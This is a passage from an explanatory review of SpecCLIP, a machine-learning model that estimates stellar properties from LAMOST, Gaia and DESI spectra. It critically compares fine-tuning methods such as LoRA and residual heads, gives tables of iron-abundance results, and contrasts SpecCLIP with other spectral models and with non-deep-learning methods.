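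The model's direct radius estimates are less suitable. Their scatter is about 0.7 solar radii, which is small for a giant but very large for a star the size of the Sun. The radius labels come from vibration data for 3,029 stars, of which 2,718 are red giants, while searches for Earth-like planets usually target smaller stars. Testing the press claim would require comparing SpecCLIP's estimates with those from existing methods for planet hosts whose radii and temperatures are precisely known.

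### The dust map and the promised catalogue

Zhao's slides from April 2026 include a map of the Milky Way's dust made with SpecCLIP. The map is labeled "Preliminary", with a note that more bins reveal more detail, but it has no error estimates. To make such a map, the team can estimate the reddening of many stars and average the results in small patches of sky. Estimates from Gaia spectra have a scatter of about 0.035 magnitudes per star, so the average of 100 stars with the same true reddening would have a random error of about 0.0035 magnitudes. Averaging does not remove errors that the stars share, such as those from the training labels. Smaller patches show finer structure but contain fewer stars, so some of the added detail may be noise.

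A dust map could help to check the metal-poor candidates, but one made without SpecCLIP would be safer, because if SpecCLIP mistakes a hot star behind thick dust for a cool star, it will probably also underestimate the dust. The map should also include distance. Thai and colleagues first used a flat map that gives the total dust in each direction, which led to wrong temperatures for 11 nearby stars because much of the dust was behind them. They corrected five with three-dimensional maps, but the other six were outside the area those maps cover.

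Zhao and colleagues also promised to apply SpecCLIP on a large scale and publish a catalogue of the results in later work. The April 2026 slides contain no announcement of a release, and no release appears to have followed by December 2026. Astronomers can run the released models themselves, but a catalogue would let them compare the same estimates and agree on which stars to observe. For the metal-poor candidates, it would be most useful if it included each star's brightness, reddening and quality flags, so that users could choose their own balance between missing metal-poor stars and following up false candidates.

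## Adapting the model to a third telescope

SpecCLIP would be more useful if astronomers could apply it to other telescopes without repeating all of the training. The team tested this on DESI, an instrument on a 4-metre telescope in Arizona that uses optical fibres to collect light from up to 5,000 objects at a time. DESI mainly maps galaxies, but it also observes millions of stars.

In DESI's first data release, Zhao and colleagues found only 8,104 stars with reliable APOGEE measurements to use as labels, compared with the roughly 100,000 labelled stars used for most of SpecCLIP's estimates. They therefore started from networks trained on LAMOST and adjusted them with a small number of DESI stars.

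### Putting DESI spectra on LAMOST's grid

SpecCLIP's LAMOST encoder accepts only spectra with 1,462 values at fixed wavelengths between 400 and 560 nm. The team removed the continuum from each DESI spectrum in the same way as for LAMOST and linearly interpolated the brightness at those wavelengths. This discards everything DESI records from 560 nm to its upper limit of about 980 nm.

Interpolation changes the wavelengths at which a spectrum is sampled but does not blur its lines to LAMOST's level. A line much narrower than the blur keeps the same total absorption in both instruments, so its depth is proportional to the resolving power. If DESI's resolving power is 2,700 at some wavelength and LAMOST's is 1,800, the line looks 50 per cent deeper in the DESI spectrum. A network trained on LAMOST spectra could therefore overestimate the star's iron content.

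A network trained on LAMOST spectra underestimated iron in iron-rich DESI stars and slightly overestimated it in iron-poor ones. The deeper lines in DESI's sharper spectra would by themselves be expected to raise both estimates, so other differences, such as noise or the fitted continuum, probably matter too. The team did not test DESI spectra blurred to LAMOST's resolution, which would have separated the effect of resolution from those other differences.

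### Four ways to reuse a trained network

The simplest option is zero-shot use, which means applying the unchanged LAMOST network to DESI spectra. The other three are forms of fine-tuning, which continues the training on a few labelled DESI stars.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight in the network change, so it can correct almost any difference between the telescopes. But with few stars to train on, the network can also fit the peculiarities of those stars and lose what it learned from LAMOST.

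A residual head leaves the original network frozen and trains a small second network beside it. The final estimate is the sum of the two outputs:

estimate = f(x) + g(x)

Here *x* is the spectrum or embedding, *f* is the frozen network and *g* is the correction. For networks that work directly on spectra, the correction has about 562,000 adjustable weights, while the frozen network has 2.06 million.

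The last option, Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), also freezes the original weights but adds a correction inside the layers. If a layer's weights form a table *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + s × A × B

where *A* has *m* rows and *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only *A* and *B*. The number *r*, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. With a rank of 1, for example, the change to each weight is simply one number for its row times one number for its column.

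A layer of 1,024 by 512 has 524,288 weights. With a rank of 8, *A* and *B* together have 8 × (1,024 + 512) = 12,288, or about 2 per cent as many. In its first study, the team used this rank for the final networks, adding 31,752 weights to a network of about 1.35 million.

In the second study, LoRA used a rank of 128, which added about 589,000 weights to the 2.06 million. For the 512-by-64 layer, *A* and *B* have 73,728 numbers, more than twice the 32,768 weights they adjust. At this rank, LoRA places no limit on the complexity of the change in that layer, which may be one reason its results in the second study are often close to those of full fine-tuning.

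### A first test with 89 labelled stars

In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested LoRA on 495 stars from DESI's early data release that also had APOGEE iron abundances. They used 89 for training, 9 for validation and 396 for testing. They compared pre-trained LAMOST embeddings with ones aligned with Gaia, and adapted different parts of the model.

Training the final network, which turns an embedding into an iron abundance, required the labelled stars. The team trained the encoder and the projection network on another 164 DESI spectra without labels, using hidden pieces of spectra and matched Gaia spectra as in SpecCLIP's original training. The table gives σ in dex, then R².

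| Part adapted with LoRA | All 396 test stars | 60 stars below −1 | 336 stars at −1 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained embedding** | | | |
| None (zero-shot) | 0.273 / 0.736 | 0.444 / −0.513 | 0.248 / 0.070 |
| Final network | 0.266 / 0.716 | 0.587 / −1.288 | 0.227 / 0.238 |
| Final network and encoder | 0.223 / 0.772 | 0.515 / −0.914 | 0.192 / 0.417 |
| **Aligned embedding** | | | |
| None (zero-shot) | 0.256 / 0.720 | 0.466 / −0.758 | 0.237 / 0.073 |
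| Final network | 0.202 / 0.794 | 0.580 / −0.836 | 0.162 / 0.511 |
| Final network, projection network and encoder | 0.230 / 0.780 | 0.597 / −0.816 | 0.185 / 0.427 |

Tuning only the final network on aligned embeddings gave the best overall result. It lowered the scatter from 0.256 to 0.202 dex, so the typical error in the amount of iron fell from about 80 to 59 per cent. But for the 60 stars with metallicity below −1, the scatter rose from 0.466 to 0.580 dex, or from a factor of 2.9 to 3.8. All four adapted versions did worse on these stars than the unadapted ones.

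The small training set probably explains much of this. If it had the same mix of stars as the test set, only about 13 of its 89 stars were below −1. Training lowers the average error over all the stars, so it can produce a correction that improves predictions for the other 76 but worsens them for those 13.

For stars at or above −1, the unadapted networks had an R² of 0.07, barely better than predicting the average for every star. The R² of more than 0.7 for the whole sample comes mainly from separating iron-poor stars from ordinary ones.

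Zhao and colleagues conclude that adapting the encoder as well can bring further gains. Doing so improved the results for the pre-trained embedding, but it raised the overall scatter for the aligned one from 0.202 to 0.230 dex. They also credit information from Gaia for the better results with aligned embeddings, although the extra projection network could account for part of the improvement. They report results for only one random choice of training stars, and because there are just 89, a different choice could change how the methods rank.

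### SpecCLIP embeddings against a simple network

The second study appeared in February 2026, and Zhao and colleagues later published it in The Astrophysical Journal. It uses far more stars than the first, 2,069 for fine-tuning and 5,539 for testing. It also adds a comparison with a plain MLP of about two million weights, which works on the spectra without an encoder or embedding. The team trained the MLP on 90,106 labelled LAMOST stars.

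The next table gives R² for iron, first for test stars above −1 and then for the 79 below −1. Each value is the average of five runs.

| Method | Simple network on spectra | Pre-trained embedding | Aligned embedding | CLIP-split embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.833 / 0.678 | 0.779 / 0.694 | 0.810 / 0.465 | 0.791 / 0.537 |
| Residual head | 0.904 / 0.636 | 0.913 / 0.196 | 0.918 / 0.003 | 0.927 / 0.219 |
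| LoRA | 0.904 / 0.571 | 0.916 / 0.031 | 0.922 / 0.131 | 0.930 / 0.133 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.911 / 0.329 | 0.918 / 0.173 | 0.922 / 0.085 | 0.931 / 0.079 |
| Trained on DESI alone | 0.878 / −0.736 | 0.886 / −1.246 | 0.542 / −0.072 | 0.759 / −0.649 |

In the seminar slides, Zhao says SpecCLIP does better than the simple MLP above −1 and worse below it. This is right for the fine-tuned networks. Above −1, CLIP-split's typical error is about 12 to 15 per cent lower than the simple MLP's with the same fine-tuning method. Below −1, with a residual head, CLIP-split's error is about 46 per cent higher.

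Before fine-tuning, the simple network is better than all three kinds of embedding above −1, while the pre-trained embedding is slightly better below −1. SpecCLIP's advantage on ordinary DESI stars therefore appears only when labelled DESI stars are available for fine-tuning.

The simple network with LoRA did best on the ratio of alpha elements to iron, [α/Fe], with an R² of 0.829, compared with 0.810 for the best embedding result. CLIP-split, the best choice for iron above −1, reached 0.796. Zhao and colleagues suggest that [α/Fe] responds more to differences in resolution and noise because it combines several elements. The fixed encoder may also suppress some of the fine detail that the simple network can read directly from the spectrum.

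Stars in the Milky Way's disc with the same iron content fall into two groups, with higher and lower [α/Fe], which roughly correspond to the thick and thin disc. When the team applied the simple network to 126,253 stars from DESI's early release, both groups appeared, even without fine-tuning. They did not appear clearly in the values from DESI's own pipeline. Predicting [α/Fe] from iron content alone could not produce two groups at the same iron content, so the network must have used other information in the spectra, though this could include indirect clues such as temperature and gravity.

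The simple network's iron and [α/Fe] estimates also agreed better with APOGEE than the DESI pipeline's did. This comparison favours the network, because most of its training labels came from APOGEE, while the pipeline fits theoretical spectra and has its own scale.

The networks trained on DESI alone are a weak baseline too. The team trained them with the same small learning rate (step size) as the other networks, although the DESI-only networks had to learn everything from 2,069 stars. With a learning rate 100 times larger, they estimated both properties better and separated the two disc groups more clearly. They still overestimated iron in iron-poor stars, so training on LAMOST first does help, but less than it appears to in the table.

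### Why fine-tuning harms the estimates below −1

The 79 iron-poor test stars are all cooler than the stars used for fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned the model only on stars hotter than 4,500 kelvin, because APOGEE's abundances are less reliable for cooler ones. The fine-tuning set included all 469 such stars with an iron abundance below −0.7 and a random 1,600 of the others. Every remaining star below −1 must therefore be cooler than 4,500 kelvin. The test set goes down to 4,000 kelvin, so the 79 stars lie between about 4,000 and 4,500 kelvin.

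The result below −1 therefore comes from cool stars, most likely giants, whose labels are the less reliable kind. All the hotter iron-poor stars were in the fine-tuning set, so the result does not show how well the fine-tuned networks would do on such stars. Zhao and colleagues caution that 79 stars is a small sample but do not discuss the temperature gap.

The gap may also explain why embeddings degrade more. Temperature affects most of the spectrum, so it probably affects many of the 768 numbers in an embedding. A correction learned from hotter stars could then be badly wrong for cool ones. One could test this directly by moving half of the cool iron-poor stars into the fine-tuning set and checking whether the results for the other half recover.

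Zhao and colleagues instead attribute this to the fine-tuning set, which is dominated by ordinary stars. Only 243 of its 2,069 stars are below −1. LoRA and full fine-tuning change the network's internal calculations, which can fit the majority at the expense of the rest. A residual head only adds a correction to the output, and for the simple network it preserved most of the original performance, with R² falling from 0.678 to 0.636. The same pattern appeared when the team varied the number of trainable weights from a few thousand to about a million, so the number of weights does not explain it.

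In the slides, Zhao adds that direct training on spectra "captures faint features better". But for stars below −1, the unadapted pre-trained embedding had an R² of 0.694, as good as the simple network's. The encoder had therefore kept enough information about iron in these stars, and most of the loss of accuracy came from the later fine-tuning. The aligned embeddings, at 0.465 and 0.537, were already worse before fine-tuning, so alignment with Gaia may have removed information that was useful for these stars.

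The difference between the two studies' results is another reason for caution. Both studies took a network trained on the pre-trained LAMOST embeddings and applied it without adaptation to DESI stars below −1. R² was −0.513 for the 60 stars in the first study and 0.694 for the 79 in the second. The second study selected its APOGEE labels more strictly and excluded the coolest stars, and a few large errors can dominate R² in samples this small.

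An astronomer who needs estimates now could use the unadapted network for stars whose iron abundance it estimates to be below −1, and a fine-tuned one for the rest. The team has not tested this combination, which would probably create a small jump in the iron scale near −1 that the user would have to smooth out. Neither study tests stars below −3, which matter most for studying the earliest generations, because APOGEE supplied all the DESI labels and has very few reliable measurements of such stars.

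### How many labelled stars are enough

The team repeated the fine-tuning on smaller samples with the same mix of stars and tested each version on the same 5,539 stars. The table gives the overall R² for iron with a residual head, except in the last row, where the network learned only from DESI.

| Labelled DESI stars | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,069 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.923 |
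| CLIP-split embedding | 0.839 | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Simple network without LAMOST | – | −0.575 | 0.098 | 0.433 | 0.826 | 0.880 |

With 200 labelled stars, the network using CLIP-split embeddings did slightly better than the simple network did with all 2,069. This is some of the best evidence for SpecCLIP in either study, and the closest to a real few-shot test, although Zhao and colleagues do not emphasise it. The advantage again comes entirely from stars above −1. Below −1, the CLIP-split network had a negative R² with 100 or 200 stars, while the simple network's R² stayed above 0.6.

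R² also doesn't reflect a drawback of fine-tuning on very small samples. For the simple network, 100 stars were enough to correct the tendency to underestimate iron in iron-rich stars, which raised R². But the typical scatter became larger than without fine-tuning, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 stars to bring the scatter back to its original level or below. Someone with only 100 labelled stars might do better by shifting and stretching the original estimates, a simple correction the team did not include.

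The computing time is negligible either way. Fully fine-tuning the simple network on about 2,000 stars and testing it takes about 20 seconds on one graphics processor.

### What remains untested

In the February 2026 study, fine-tuning changed only the small networks that produce the final estimates. The SpecCLIP encoders, already trained on LAMOST and Gaia, stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues explain that adapting the whole model may require much larger samples. The first study did adapt an encoder with 164 spectra, but only through LoRA's small additions.

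The comparison with the simple network therefore shows how well LAMOST embeddings transfer to DESI, but leaves open how well SpecCLIP could perform with an encoder trained on DESI spectra from the start. Training that encoder would require no labels, and DESI has more than a million stellar spectra. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might outperform the simple network.

They also caution that the LAMOST encoder is modest in size and that they tested only iron and [α/Fe], so temperature and gravity may behave differently. In the April 2026 slides, Zhao concludes that a foundation model (a large model trained for many tasks) should have "more model capacity, physical input, complete training datasets".

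The results most clearly support the call for fuller training data, since the failures occur where the fine-tuning set has few or no stars. The evidence for greater capacity is weaker, because the simple network is about a twentieth the size of the encoder yet did better on [α/Fe]. The slides do not define "physical input". It could mean adding synthetic spectra for rare types of star, but that would bring back the mismatch between theoretical and real spectra.

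### Models trained on many surveys at once

SpecCLIP needs a separate encoder for each survey, so adding a telescope means either training another encoder or resampling the new spectra onto an existing wavelength grid. *Universal Spectral Tokenization via Self-Supervised Panchromatic Representation Learning* (Shen, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a single encoder trained on spectra from DESI, GALAH, APOGEE and the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS). This encoder cuts each spectrum into pieces of 32 points and adds numbers that depend on the wavelength of each point. It can therefore locate a line by wavelength without resampling, even when two instruments record the line at different positions in the list.

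This removes SpecCLIP's restriction to 400–560 nm. A small added network estimated iron abundance from APOGEE spectra with a scatter of 0.02 dex, about as well as specialised methods, but the paper does not test estimates of stellar properties across surveys.

*OmniSpectra* (Islam, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more directly. Its model has only 12.2 million weights and was trained on 6.4 million spectra from eight surveys. It represents wavelength on a logarithmic scale, as SpecCLIP does for LAMOST spectra. The 2025 encoder, retrained on the same data, predicted iron abundance from APOGEE spectra with an R² of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the OmniSpectra model. On SDSS spectra, which are less detailed, the values were 0.41 and 0.58, so neither model predicts iron well from such spectra.

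They then trained a version on SDSS spectra alone and froze its encoder. This version lost little accuracy on APOGEE, even though APOGEE's infrared range does not overlap with that of SDSS. This suggests that a frozen encoder can be useful for an instrument it was not trained on. But the small network on top of the encoder was still trained on about 10,000 labelled examples, around five times as many as in SpecCLIP's second DESI study. The DESI part of the test appears to concern galaxies rather than stars.

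*AION-1* (2025), a larger model for many kinds of astronomical data, combines Gaia's XP spectra and brightness measurements with DESI spectra to estimate stellar properties. When Islam and colleagues tested its public version on SDSS stars, it did much worse than the other pre-trained models.

A more conventional approach has produced the largest finished result. In *Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning*, Shen, Speagle and Ho (2026) skipped pre-training and trained one network on labelled stars from APOGEE, GALAH, DESI and Gaia's Radial Velocity Spectrometer together. Their catalogue covers about 3.3 million spectra, including 1.8 million from DESI. For stars observed by two surveys, the iron estimates typically differed by less than 0.01 dex on average. SpecCLIP is meant to provide this kind of common scale but has no comparable published check.

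At the other extreme, Ting and Saad (2026), in *Armillary*, did without deep learning altogether. Yuan-Sen Ting is also a co-author of both DESI studies with SpecCLIP. The method compares two stars by where their absorption lies. Within each short stretch of the spectrum, it scales the total absorption to 1 and adds it up from the blue end to the red. The distance between stars *i* and *j* is the area between the two resulting curves:

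W = ∫ |F_i(λ) − F_j(λ)| dλ

The program adds up these distances over all the stretches and links each star to its nearest neighbours. For stars that aren't directly linked, it measures how different they are by the shortest path through the network. Labels then spread along the links from a few stars to all the others, so unlabelled stars help to fill the gaps between labelled ones.

The next table compares results on DESI spectra. The figures for Ting and Saad are for overall metal content, which is close to [Fe/H].

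| Source | Labelled DESI stars | Scatter (dex) | Test stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, SpecCLIP | 89 | 0.202 | 396 stars of all kinds |
| Ting and Saad | 32 | 0.203 | Dwarfs and giants, fairly noisy spectra |
| Ting and Saad | 2,048 | 0.047 | Giants, low-noise spectra |
| Shen and colleagues | 5,952, plus 292,337 from other surveys | 0.041 | 661 stars, mainly red giants |

The methods can't be ranked by these numbers, because the test stars differ so much. Low-noise spectra of giants are much easier to measure than those of a mixed sample. Shen and colleagues also took their labels from another neural network, whose output is smoother and easier to reproduce than direct measurements. Even so, a method without deep learning got similar precision to SpecCLIP's with about a third as many labels. The SpecCLIP team would have to compare the methods on the same stars to show that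 the embeddings are worth the extra effort.

All these DESI results are limited by their labels, which trace back to APOGEE. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) points out that transferring labels from one survey to another also transfers the limits of the reference instrument and of the stars that both surveys observed. In SpecCLIP's second study, only about 320 of the 7,608 stars had [Fe/H] below −1, so the sample doesn't represent iron-poor stars well, whichever network is used.

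### The planned extensions

In the original SpecCLIP paper, Zhao and colleagues planned to add spectra from DESI, APOGEE, and the Prime Focus Spectrograph (PFS) on Japan's Subaru telescope, as well as LAMOST's medium-resolution spectra. Only the DESI spectra appear to have been added by December 2026. Zhao's slides from April still list PFS among the surveys for the coming years.

Even the DESI work departed from the plan to train a new encoder for each instrument and align it with the existing ones. Both studies used the LAMOST encoder for DESI spectra instead. SpecCLIP therefore has no DESI encoder or decoder and cannot translate a Gaia spectrum into a DESI spectrum.

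The same shortcut would not work for APOGEE, whose infrared spectra share no wavelengths with the LAMOST window. LAMOST's medium-resolution spectra cover only part of that window, so resampling them would leave large gaps. Both would need new encoders, so adding them would be a better test of whether SpecCLIP can be extended beyond its first two telescopes.
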